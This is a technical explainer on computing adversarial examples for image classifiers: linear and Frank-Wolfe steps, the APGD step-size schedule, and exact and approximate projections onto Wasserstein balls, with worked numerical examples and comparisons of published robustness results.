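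The step can also go too far. Suppose the radius is 1 and the loss is a − a², where a is the change to one pixel. The slope at zero is 1, so the linear step goes to a = 1, where the loss is back to 0. The maximum is 0.25, at a = 0.5. With a radius of 0.1, the linear step lands on the largest loss within the radius, at a = 0.1. The loss there is 0.09, while the linear formula predicts 0.1.

In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) bound this error for training a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The policy's cost depends on how often it visits each situation and takes each action. The parameters of the cost function are uncertain but lie in an lp ball around an estimate. The general method alternates between several projected ascent steps, which find parameters that raise the cost, and one step that improves the policy against those parameters.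 For lp balls with p above 1, they also give a version that replaces all the ascent steps with the dual-norm formula, using a single gradient at the estimate.

If the cost is concave in the parameters, the formula falls short of the true maximum by at most

½ × K × c² × ε²

K is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes from point to point, and c is the largest straight-line distance from the centre to any point of the unit lp ball. c is 1 for p up to 2, but above 2 it grows with the number of parameters because the ball's corners lie further out. With 100 parameters and p = 4, the bound is ten times as large as for an l2 ball of the same radius. Halving the radius divides the bound by four.

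If the cost is not concave, the linear approximation can be too low at the true maximum and too high at the chosen point, and the same reasoning gives a bound twice as large. Training the policy is also harder, because the worst parameters can jump when the policy changes slightly. For non-concave costs, Liu and colleagues use a different algorithm, which adds a penalty for moving far from the last solution. Even in the concave case, the formula leaves a constant term in their convergence bound that longer training does not remove. Their experiments tested only the projected and penalised algorithms, so the evidence for the formula version is theoretical.

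A rough maximum is enough for some purposes. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the result of an action, and altered the training data to make prediction harder. For each alteration, they took one sign step of 1.25 times the radius and clipped it. Planning with the trained models improved about as much as when PGD was used to alter the data, with much less computation. This comparison measures how useful the altered data are for training, so a single step could do as well as PGD even if it falls far short of the worst case.

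### Frank-Wolfe: part of the way to the linear maximum

The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, repeats the linear step without ever leaving the set. At each point xₜ it finds the point vₜ of S at which the linear approximation is highest, and then moves a fraction γₜ of the way there:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ × (vₜ − xₜ)

S is convex and contains both xₜ and vₜ, so it contains the whole line segment between them, and no projection is needed. A common choice is γₜ = 2/(t + 2), which gives 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on from t = 0. Chen and colleagues note that the first l-infinity step from the nominal input with γ = 1 is FGSM.

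On the two-pixel disc, the first Frank-Wolfe step reaches (0.37, 0.93) with a loss of 8.83. The gradient there is (11.3, 8.7), so the next target is (0.79, 0.61). Moving two-thirds of the way gives (0.65, 0.72), slightly inside the disc, with a loss of 9.56. A third step raises the loss to 9.80, whereas projected ascent reached 10.0 in two steps. Frank-Wolfe is slower here because it moves in straight lines through the disc, while the maximum lies on the curved edge.

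The Frank-Wolfe gap measures the progress still available to first order:

gap = max of g · (v − x) over all v in S

The gap is zero exactly when x is stationary. It also limits how much higher the maximum can be than the loss at x, but only if the loss is concave. At (−0.8, −0.6), where projected ascent got stuck, the gap is zero, so Frank-Wolfe stops too, although the maximum is almost 10 higher. Chen and colleagues proved that a version of Frank-Wolfe with momentum reduces the gap in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so a gap ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many steps. Their proof assumes a smooth loss, which many networks do not have.

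They recommend the method partly because its results tend to stay closer to the original image, while PGD tends to finish on or near the edge of the ball. Staying closer helps an attacker who wants the smallest visible change, but it doesn't help measure the worst-case loss at a fixed radius, where any point in the ball is allowed regardless of its distance from the original.

Keeping pixels within their valid range requires only a small adjustment to the step. In l-infinity, each pixel moves toward the furthest value that both the norm bound and the pixel range allow. In l1, the budget goes to the pixel with the steepest gradient until that pixel reaches black or white, then to the next steepest, until the budget runs out.

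### What skipping the projection saves

For l2 and l-infinity balls, using the linear step instead of projection saves almost no time, because both operations are short formulas. For the l1 ball, the linear step only looks for the largest slope. The best projection methods also take time proportional to n, but Combettes and Pokutta measured the linear step as about 100 times faster on long lists. The linear step also saves time on harder sets. On the nuclear norm ball, it needs only the largest singular value and its directions, whereas projection needs all the singular values and their directions. It may also save time on Wasserstein balls, whose projections have no general formula.

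For practical purposes, the linear step is never harder than projection, as the title of *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) states. Anyone who can project can approximate the linear maximum by taking a very long step along the gradient and projecting the result.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the time spent on the l1 projection should barely shorten a step, because the backward pass takes much longer. Yet *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) reports that, on a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, one Frank-Wolfe step took 1.3 milliseconds per image and one PGD step took 162. Most of this difference must come from something other than the projection, such as how the programs process images in batches, because FGSM needs no l1 projection and still took 154 milliseconds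 in the same test. On a larger network, a vision transformer, five steps took 1.94 seconds with Frank-Wolfe and 2.09 with PGD.

Their accuracy results are more informative about step direction. With an l1 radius of 64/255, ten steps of PGD lowered accuracy only from 94.37% to 94.19%, while Frank-Wolfe lowered it to 92.08%. PGD changed almost all of the 3,072 colour values, which spread the small perturbation too thinly to have much effect, while Frank-Wolfe changed fewer than three on average. The comparison supports using steps that suit the l1 norm, which projected ascent could also take, but it covers only very small balls. The l1 radius in *Mind the Box*, for example, was 12. More elaborate versions of Frank-Wolfe brought no significant gain.

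### Step size, momentum and the APGD schedule

For losses that are not linear, projected ascent still needs a step size, and a fixed one can fail even in one dimension. On the loss a − a², sign steps of 0.4 starting from a = 0 go to 0.4 and then cycle between 0.8 and 0.4, reaching a loss of at most 0.24. Halving the step to 0.2 and restarting from 0.4 gives a new cycle between 0.6 and 0.4. Halving it again and restarting from 0.4 reaches the maximum at a = 0.5.

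Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated this in Auto-PGD, or APGD, and built two versions of it into AutoAttack, which they introduced in the same paper. The user sets only the number of steps. APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and halves it when progress slows. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If z is the point that an ordinary projected step would reach, the next point is

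xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + 0.75 × (z − xₜ) + 0.25 × (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check did not change the step size and the highest loss found has not increased since. After each halving, the search returns to the best point found so far. It explores the ball with large steps during the long first period, then refines what it found during the shorter later ones.

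Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD that used the same momentum but a fixed step size. They tested seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on four classifiers trained to resist attacks. The fixed-step versions levelled off early, and APGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps. Since the momentum was identical, the gain came from APGD's step-size schedule and its returns to the best point together. Removing momentum from PGD clearly lowered the loss it reached on handwritten digits, but otherwise made little difference.

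A broader test covered 43 classifiers, with 100 steps and five restarts for each attack. On 32 of them, APGD gave lower robust accuracy than the best of six fixed versions. The average gain was small. APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Changing the loss function had a larger effect, bringing APGD's average down to 48.53%. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss that does not change when all the classifier's scores are multiplied by the same number, which avoids gradients that round to zero.

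The best fixed step size varied between classifiers, which is the main argument for an automatic schedule. APGD did worse than a fixed step mostly on classifiers where a constant step of 2ε worked best. In l-infinity, if no component of the gradient is zero, a sign step of that size from anywhere in the ball ends at a corner after clipping, so the search keeps jumping between corners. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences used in these classifiers distort the gradient, and they compare the jumps to an informed random search.

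## How is an image projected onto a Wasserstein ball?

No formula gives the projection of an image onto a Wasserstein ball, so each projection requires a numerical search, and an attack may need several hundred projections for one image. Researchers have therefore either approximated the projection or reformulated the attack to make exact projection practical. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack with an approximate projection left 65.6% of images correctly classified, while an attack with an exact projection left 3.4% at the same radius.

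### A plan with n² entries

The mass here is the brightness of the n pixels of one colour, scaled to add up to 1. Let x be the original image, w the image that an uphill step proposes, and z the projection. In the transport plan Π, the mass Πᵢⱼ moves from pixel i to pixel j at a cost of Cᵢⱼ per unit, usually the straight-line distance. Wong and colleagues define the projection as the image z that minimises

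½ × [(w₁ − z₁)² + … + (wₙ − zₙ)²]

for some plan that meets these conditions:

- no entry of Π is negative
- row i of Π adds up to xᵢ, the mass that pixel i starts with
- column j of Π adds up to zⱼ, the mass that pixel j ends with
- the total cost, the sum of all Πᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ, is at most the radius ε

The projection is a quadratic programme, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels in each colour, so the transport plan for one colour has 1,048,576 entries. A general-purpose solver can solve it, but too slowly to run at every step of an attack.

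Projecting onto the l1 ball, which also has a budget, required only a sort. With a transport budget, the pixels still depend on each other even when the multiplier on the budget is known. The final brightness of pixel j is the sum of column j of the transport plan, so the amount that pixel i should send there depends on what every other pixel sends. If we knew which entries of the best plan were zero, we could find the others by solving linear equations, but we can't identify the zeros by sorting. Even checking whether w is inside the ball requires solving a linear programme.

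"Nearest" in this definition is still measured by pixel differences. One could use transport cost instead, as *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) does for sets of mass distributions on a grid, but then the nearest point may not be unique. Some later attacks, such as the one in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), put the ball around the whole data distribution. A common variant in that setting replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on distance, as *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) notes.

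### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding an entropy term to the objective:

γ × (sum of all Πᵢⱼ × log Πᵢⱼ)

This term is lowest when the plan spreads mass evenly, and the weight γ controls its influence. Cuturi had used the same device in 2013 to compute ordinary Wasserstein distances quickly, with a procedure known as the Sinkhorn iteration. The term keeps every entry of the plan above zero wherever there is mass to send, so there are no zeros to find. The best plan then has the form

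Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ × bⱼ × Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−λCᵢⱼ − 1)

There is one factor aᵢ for each row, one factor bⱼ for each column, and a single number λ that acts as a price on distance. The logarithms of the factors, together with λ, are the dual variables, the multipliers attached to the constraints. For one colour of the small photograph, they reduce about a million unknowns to 2,049. The projected image follows from the column factors:

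zⱼ = wⱼ − γ × log bⱼ

The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, updates these unknowns in turn and repeats until they settle.

1. It sets aᵢ to xᵢ divided by the sum of bⱼ × Kᵢⱼ over all j. Each row of the plan then adds up to the mass that its pixel starts with.
2. It chooses bⱼ so that the mass arriving at pixel j equals zⱼ. The equation is wⱼ − γ × log bⱼ = bⱼ × (sum of aᵢ × Kᵢⱼ over all i). The unknown appears both inside and outside a logarithm, so the solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of y × eʸ.
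3. It adjusts λ with a Newton step, adding (cost − ε) divided by the sum of Πᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ². The price rises when the plan is over budget and falls when it is under. If the step would make λ negative, the algorithm shortens it.

Each round still works through all n² pairs of pixels several times. Wong and colleagues therefore allowed mass to move only within a small square around its starting pixel, usually 5 by 5. Each pixel then has 25 possible destinations instead of 1,024, and the work grows in proportion to n. On CIFAR-10 the algorithm converged in about 30 to 40 rounds, at 0.02 seconds per round for a batch of 100 images. This local transport only removes options, so the resulting image is always inside the full ball. However, some images in the ball can no longer be reached, because a 5 by 5 square limits movement to two pixels horizontally or vertically. In tests on handwritten digits,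 squares of 5 by 5 and larger gave similar results, while 3 by 3 made the attack weaker.

Wong and colleagues used this projection to attack a standard CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly labeled 94.7% of unaltered images. They started with a radius of 0.001 and enlarged the ball by a factor of 1.17 at intervals until the label changed or 400 steps had passed. A radius of 0.01 was enough to fool the classifier on a quarter of the images. At a radius of 0.1, which allows 10% of the brightness to move by one pixel, accuracy fell to 3%.

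They then trained a classifier on images altered by a shorter version of the attack. Its accuracy was 80.7% on unaltered images and 76% under attack at radius 0.1. Another classifier, trained to be provably robust in the l-infinity norm but not trained on the Wasserstein attack, still had 61% accuracy under attack, down from 66% on unaltered images.

Apart from a problem with pixel limits, described below, the approximate projection returns a point inside the ball, so the changes it finds are genuine. But that point is not the nearest one, and an attack that repeatedly uses such points can miss damaging images. Wong and colleagues saw a sign of this when they gave the entropy term more weight. The projected images became blurred, and at the heaviest weights the attack found no damaging image.

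### What the entropy term costs

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the approximation. They generated two random images of 20 by 20 pixels, separated by a Wasserstein distance of 0.797, and projected the second onto balls around the first. The projection onto a ball of radius 0.5 should be at distance 0.5 from the first image, but projected Sinkhorn returned points at distances between 0.267 and 0.437. Reducing the weight of the entropy term brought the result closer to the boundary but raised the number of rounds from 28 to 205, and the smallest weight they tried caused numerical failure.

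The second image was already inside the ball of radius 1, at a distance of 0.797 from the center, so the projection should have left it unchanged. Projected Sinkhorn instead moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the original image is (0.8, 0.2), the pixels are one unit apart, and the radius is 0.1. In the extreme case where the entropy term outweighs everything else, the transport plan spreads mass as evenly as the radius allows. It moves a tenth of each pixel's mass to the other, 0.08 one way and 0.02 back, which adds up to the full 0.1. The result is (0.74, 0.26), only 0.06 from the original because part of the movement cancels out. The projection gives this result whatever the gradient step was, so it would erase a small step the other way, to (0.82, 0.18).

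In practice the entropy term has a much smaller weight, and its influence depends on how far the proposed image lies from the ball. The squared differences in the objective outweigh the entropy term when a large step puts the image far outside the ball, but they are close to zero when a small step leaves it inside or just beyond the edge. The entropy term then dominates, and each projection pulls the image back towards the middle of the ball, so the search stays near the centre. Wu and colleagues found that steps of 0.01 or less barely reduced accuracy. Steps of 0.1 or 1 made progress, but the loss fluctuated and stayed well below what their own attacks reached. On 100 handwritten digits with a radius of 0.5, the approximate attack's images were on average only 0.11 from the originals.

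The same effect explains why, as Wong and colleagues noticed, the changes in their altered images traced the outlines of the objects. If every pixel spreads its mass over its neighbours, the movements cancel in areas of uniform brightness and leave a net change only at edges. With an accurate projection, the changes are sparse and do not follow the outlines. When Wu and colleagues increased the entropy term in one of their methods, the changes followed the outlines again.

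### Exact projection in the space of plans

Wu and colleagues removed the approximation by searching over plans instead of images. If a plan's row sums equal x and its transport cost is within the budget, its column sums form a permitted image. The attack can therefore take its uphill steps on the plan, with the same set of reachable images and the same worst-case loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to Πᵢⱼ equals its derivative with respect to pixel j, so one ordinary backward pass gives the gradient for the whole plan.

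The column sums no longer have to meet a target, which leaves a fixed total for each row and one budget for the whole table. Dykstra's algorithm can combine the two, but Wu and colleagues found it slow, so they attached a multiplier λ to the budget instead. If G is the plan after an uphill step, the nearest plan for a given λ is found by subtracting λ × Cᵢⱼ from each entry of G and projecting each row onto the simplex with total xᵢ. Projecting a row takes a sort. The resulting plan never uses more of the budget as λ rises, so bisection finds the right λ.

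The three bins from earlier, with masses (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a radius of 0.1, show the procedure. Suppose the loss rises with the mass in bin 3, and a step adds 0.3 to every entry in that column:

| | to bin 1 | to bin 2 | to bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from bin 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| from bin 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| from bin 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The rows must add up to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Different values of λ give these plans:

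| λ | Mass from bin 1 to bin 3 | Mass from bin 2 to bin 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.14 the plan meets the budget exactly, and the new image is (0.49, 0.22, 0.29). Without a penalty on distance, the same amount would move to bin 3 from each of the other two bins. The penalty reduces the longer move much more than the shorter one.

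Wu and colleagues derived an upper limit for λ. This limit was usually between 2 and 3 in their experiments, so about 15 halvings determine λ to within 0.0001. They recommend using the upper end of the final interval because it keeps the plan within budget. Each halving takes time of order n² log n, or n × k² × log k when mass can move only within a k by k square. On the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, one round ran five to seven times faster than a round of projected Sinkhorn.

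"Exact" here means that the method finds the nearest plan, up to that small tolerance. Adding up the columns of that plan does not generally give the nearest image, and finding the nearest image still requires iteration. In the test with two random images, Wu and colleagues' plan-space search reached the correct distances, 0.500 and 0.797, when its objective was the squared pixel distance. But an attack doesn't need the nearest image, because it can keep the plan from one step to the next.

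Exact projection matters in other transport problems too. *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov–Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026) projects plans whose row and column totals are both fixed, with no limit on cost. It proves that the error of an unfinished projection is at most a constant times the amount by which the totals miss their targets, so a solver can use that amount to decide when to stop.

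### The Frank-Wolfe variant

Frank-Wolfe needs no projection, but each step requires finding the transport plan that maximises the linear approximation to the loss. This problem also reduces almost entirely to finding a single multiplier, λ. For a given λ, the best plan moves all of each pixel's mass to the destination where the slope of the loss minus λ times the distance is highest.

The right λ does not always determine the plan. If bin 3 in the three-bin example has a slope of 1 and the others have a slope of 0, the best plan moves only 0.1, from bin 2 to bin 3. When λ is slightly below 1, all of bin 2's mass moves, and the transport cost of 0.3 exceeds the ball's radius. When λ is slightly above 1, nothing moves. At exactly 1, every split of bin 2's mass between bins 2 and 3 is equally good, and a rounding error can produce an image outside the ball.

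Wu and colleagues added an entropy term at this point, so that each pixel divides its mass smoothly among destinations. With a weight of 0.001, a λ of about 1.0007 makes bin 2 send a third of its mass, which is the 0.1 required. The term does much less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn, because bisection takes about the same number of rounds whatever the weight, so the weight can be very small. Each round is two to three times faster than in the exact projection, since no row needs sorting. The step size follows a fixed schedule, so it needs no tuning.

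The results on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, as robust accuracy in per cent, were:

| Radius | Projected Sinkhorn, original entropy weight | Projected Sinkhorn, lighter entropy term | Exact plan projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| 0.003 | 89.5 | 78.3 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.005 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The second column uses the setting that Wong and colleagues chose, and the third uses the lightest entropy term that ran without numerical trouble. The comparison gives projected Sinkhorn an advantage, because Wu and colleagues kept only their own attack's images within the valid pixel range. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of larger images, the exact projection left 7% at radius 0.005 and projected Sinkhorn left 38.1% at best.

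### Dimming and clipping

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found two flaws in the original definition and its use. The definition compares images only after scaling each one's pixel values to sum to 1, so it doesn't measure differences in overall brightness. An image dimmed to a thirtieth of its brightness is at distance zero from the original. Dimming handwritten digits this way, without any search, made the classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained against their attack misclassify 86% of them. The attack had never produced such dimmed images because it restored the original sum after each projection.

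The second flaw comes from clipping pixel values to the valid range. Clipping never takes an image out of a norm ball, but it can take one out of a Wasserstein ball, because it removes mass and so increases the unclipped pixels' share of the total.

Suppose a row of five pixels has brightness (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.6), which totals 2, and the budget is a Wasserstein distance of 0.2. A step moves 0.4 from the second pixel to the first, giving (1.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.6). This moves a fifth of the mass by one pixel, so the distance is 0.2. Clipping the first pixel to 1 lowers the total to 1.7, which raises the last pixel's share from 30% to 35% even though its brightness hasn't changed. To match the new shares, some mass must move from the second pixel to the fifth. The distance is now 0.297, about 50% more than the budget.

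Clipping had done little harm in the original attack because its images often used less than half of the budget. Once Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack so that it reached the boundary, clipping made the images exceed the budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases. An attack that exceeds its budget no longer gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss within the ball.

Their repaired ball contains only images with the same total brightness as the original, every pixel in the valid range, and a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. To project onto it, they kept projected Sinkhorn and added a multiplier for each pixel that would otherwise exceed the maximum brightness. The extra constraint raised the running time on the handwritten digits from 34 minutes to 78, but starting each projection from the previous step's multipliers reduced it to 38. The algorithm stops only when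 the plan exceeds its transport limit by at most 1% and the total brightness is within 1% of its target.

Repairing the projection let Hu and colleagues safely take larger steps. They also followed the gradient itself instead of the signs of its components. They then attacked the CIFAR-10 classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained. At a radius of 100 divided by the number of pixels, or about 0.1 for 1,024 pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 82% under the original attack. Larger steps lowered this to 55%, and following the gradient lowered it to 20%. The repair alone did not make the attack stronger. The average radius needed to fool a standard digit classifier was 0.443 with the original attack, 0.460 with only the projection repaired, and 0.135 with the new steps as well.

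Gradient steps probably work better than sign steps because a transport budget, like an l1 budget, is best used on a few very effective moves. Sign steps instead give every pixel the same weight.

Wu and colleagues attacked the same trained classifier and also found much less robustness than first reported. At radius 0.005, its accuracy was 81.0% under projected Sinkhorn, 42.2% under exact plan projection and 41.2% under Frank-Wolfe. On the corresponding digit classifier at radius 0.5, exact plan projection reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 0.6%. The classifiers had mostly learned to resist the weak attack they were trained against. A CIFAR-10 classifier that Wu and colleagues trained with Frank-Wolfe kept 56.8% accuracy at radius 0.005 under the strongest of the three attacks. The radii in the two papers are not directly comparable for colour images, because Hu and colleagues add up the distances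 for the three colours, while Wu and colleagues apply one budget to the combined mass of all three.

Wu and colleagues instead ignored the pixel range during the search and enforced it at the end, with a slower projection that includes the limits. The final images are valid, but this last step can weaken the attack because the search did not account for the limits. Against the digit classifier trained by Wong and colleagues, the Frank-Wolfe attack left 0.8% accuracy at radius 0.1 and 0.0% at radius 0.5 before the final projection, but 4.8% and 39.6% after it. The true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the 39.6% is an overestimate.

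### One-dimensional signals

Transport is much simpler along a line, because mass moving between two points must pass through every point in between. The net amount that crosses between bin i and bin i + 1 is the difference between the two distributions' cumulative sums up to bin i. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute values of these differences, so one pass through the signal computes it. Levine and Feizi (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Smoothing* that describing a signal by these net amounts therefore turns the Wasserstein ball into an l1 ball.

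Suppose a step takes the three bins from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The cumulative sums go from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.7, so the crossings are 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to a distance of 0.3. For a radius of 0.1, the l1 projection subtracts 0.1 from each crossing, leaving 0.1 and 0, which gives the bins (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). As long as no bin becomes negative, the sort finds exactly the signal in the ball with the nearest crossings. With four or more bins, this can differ from the nearest signal in the ordinary sense.

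In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) attacked classifiers of heart recordings. They used the cumulative formula only to measure distance. To project a signal onto the Wasserstein ball, they reduced its distance from the original by gradient descent until it entered the ball, which may miss the nearest point. Clipping the signal to an l-infinity ball first gave the descent a better starting point and generally raised the success rate. At best, the attack fooled the classifier on 100% of the signals in one data set, and on 62% and 74% in two others. In those two, the success rate fell when they enlarged either ball beyond a certain size, a sign that the search was failing.

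### Flows between neighbouring pixels

Levine and Feizi extended the idea to images. If the distance between two pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them, mass can move from one to the other through neighbouring pixels without travelling any farther. A list of net flows between neighbours can therefore replace the full plan. For one colour of a 32 by 32 photograph, the list has 1,984 numbers, while the full plan has about a million. The Wasserstein distance equals the smallest l1 norm among all flows that turn one image into the other.

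There are usually many such flows, because moving mass around a loop of pixels doesn't change the image. This doesn't hinder an attack, because every flow with an l1 norm of at most ε produces an image within the budget, and every image in the ball has at least one such flow. If distances are measured in a straight line instead of along the pixel grid, the transport cost differs by a factor of at most √2, which is the difference for a diagonal move.

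Levine and Feizi wanted this description for certificates, which are hard to obtain for Wasserstein balls. Wong and colleagues had noted that a small budget is enough to empty or fill any single pixel. Interval bound propagation, which bounds each pixel separately, must therefore let every pixel range from black to white, which makes its bounds useless.

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, ran a projected gradient attack on the flows. Their uncertainty set is an l1 ball around the original image's flow, but the flows must not take more mass from a pixel than it has, which adds one linear constraint per pixel, each involving up to four flows. The l1 sort alone no longer gives the projection, so they used a standard convex solver, with far fewer unknowns than a full plan requires. In first experiments with 30 steps per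 attack, their attack took about 1/160 as long as that of Wong and colleagues, but needed changes about 1.2 times as large to fool the classifier. They had not yet evaluated it thoroughly and did not compare it with the stronger attacks from 2020.

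## When can a Gaussian distribution be projected onto a Wasserstein ball by formula?

A Gaussian distribution has a closed-form projection onto a Wasserstein ball if the centre of the ball is also Gaussian and the nearest point is measured by 2-Wasserstein distance. The projection moves the mean and the spread part of the way back towards those of the centre. Each point in this ball is a population of inputs, not a single image. The projection for images had no such formula, partly because it used transport cost to define the ball but pixel differences to find the nearest point.

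### The distance between two Gaussians

The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is based on the sum of each amount of mass times the square of the distance it travels. W₂ is the square root of the smallest such sum over all transport plans. Moving a tenth of the mass by 1 unit therefore no longer counts the same as moving all of it by 0.1. The first gives a distance of 0.32 and the second 0.1, so concentrating the movement on a few inputs uses up the allowed distance faster.

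On a line, a Gaussian is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Every point of the first curve can be written as m₁ + s₁z, where z is how many standard deviations the point lies from the mean. Send it to m₂ + s₂z, the corresponding point of the second curve. The point moves by

(m₂ − m₁) + (s₂ − s₁)z

and since z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared movement is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². No plan does better, because on a line the cheapest plan keeps the points in order, as this one does.

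In d dimensions, a Gaussian has a mean vector m and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in every direction. An isotropic Gaussian has the same standard deviation s in all directions and no correlations, so each coordinate adds a term of the same kind:

W₂² = |m₁ − m₂|² + d(s₁ − s₂)²

For any two Gaussians, Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, give the formula

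W₂² = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances have the same principal axes, the trace is the sum of the squared entries of Σ₁^½ − Σ₂^½.

This expression is also a lower bound on the distance between any two distributions with these means and covariances, Gaussian or not. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) calls it the Gelbrich bound.

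### Isotropic Gaussians: a rescaling

If we describe each isotropic Gaussian by the coordinates m and √d × s, the isotropic formula becomes Pythagoras' theorem, and W₂ is the straight-line distance between the points. The isotropic Gaussians therefore form half of a Euclidean space (half because s must be positive), and the part of the Wasserstein ball inside this family is an l2 ball. Projecting onto it takes one division, as it did for images.

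Let the centre have mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, let D be the distance of the proposed Gaussian from the centre, and let ε be the radius. If D is greater than ε, the projection is

m → m₀ + (ε/D)(m − m₀)

s → s₀ + (ε/D)(s − s₀)

In a 100-dimensional example, the ball has radius 1 and its centre has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A step gives a mean of length 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The change in standard deviation contributes √d × 0.4 = 10 × 0.4 = 4 to the distance, so D = √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both changes by 5 gives a mean of length 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.08. Raising the standard deviation by 0.1 adds as much distance as moving the mean by 1, because the spread increases in all 100 coordinates.

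### Full covariances: stopping part of the way

With full covariances, the Gaussians no longer form a Euclidean space, but the projection still has a formula. *Averaging on the Bures-Wasserstein manifold* (2021) describes the transport path between two distributions in terms of particles. Each particle is drawn from the first distribution and moves in a straight line at constant speed to the destination given by the optimal transport plan. The path consists of the distributions of the particles' positions at each time t.

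Lanzetti, Bolognani and Dörfler (2022), in *First-order Conditions for Optimization in the Wasserstein Space*, use the fact that distance along such a path grows in proportion to time. If the path runs from the centre to a proposal at distance D, the distribution at time t, as a fraction of the whole path, is t × D from the centre. The projection of the proposal is therefore the distribution at t = ε/D.

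The stopping point is the nearest distribution in the ball, by the same triangle-inequality argument as for the l2 ball. The argument does not require the distributions to be Gaussian, so no non-Gaussian distribution in the ball is nearer.

What the Gaussian shape provides is the path itself. The cheapest plan between two Gaussians is an affine map, a stretch along certain axes plus a shift. Stopping it early gives another affine map, so every distribution on the path is Gaussian. If the centre has covariance Σ₀ and C is the matrix of the stretch, the projected covariance is

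Σ = ((1 − t)I + tC) Σ₀ ((1 − t)I + tC)

where I is the identity matrix. Delon and Desolneux give C in terms of matrix square roots, which take time of order d³ to compute. When the centre has mean 0 and covariance I, C is simply the square root of the proposed covariance, and the rule becomes

Σ^½ → I + t(Σ^½ − I)

The projection shrinks the mean by the same factor t and moves the square root of the covariance, rather than the covariance itself, towards the identity.

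The difference matters even in two dimensions. Suppose the radius is 1 and a step leaves the mean at 0 but produces the first matrix below as the covariance. Each pair of brackets holds one row.

| | Covariance | Its square root | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | (5, 4), (4, 5) | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 2 |
| Projection, t = ½ | (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) | 1 |
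| Average of proposed and central covariance | (3, 2), (2, 3) | (1.62, 0.62), (0.62, 1.62) | 1.24 |

Averaging the covariances directly leaves the search about 24% outside the ball.

When the centre has identity covariance, the ball is also an ordinary Euclidean ball in the coordinates m and Σ^½. Bertsekas's convergence result therefore carries over as long as the steps use the same coordinates and Σ^½ stays a valid square root. For Wasserstein balls in general, Lanzetti and colleagues point out that the distance to a fixed distribution is not convex along transport paths, and a path between two members of a ball can leave it.

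### A search over tasks for in-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, used the isotropic projection to study in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each synthetic task is a list of 20 weights, and each output is the weighted sum of an input's entries plus noise. The model receives a few inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for a new input. The uncertainty set is a W₂ ball around the distribution of tasks, and the loss is the model's average error.

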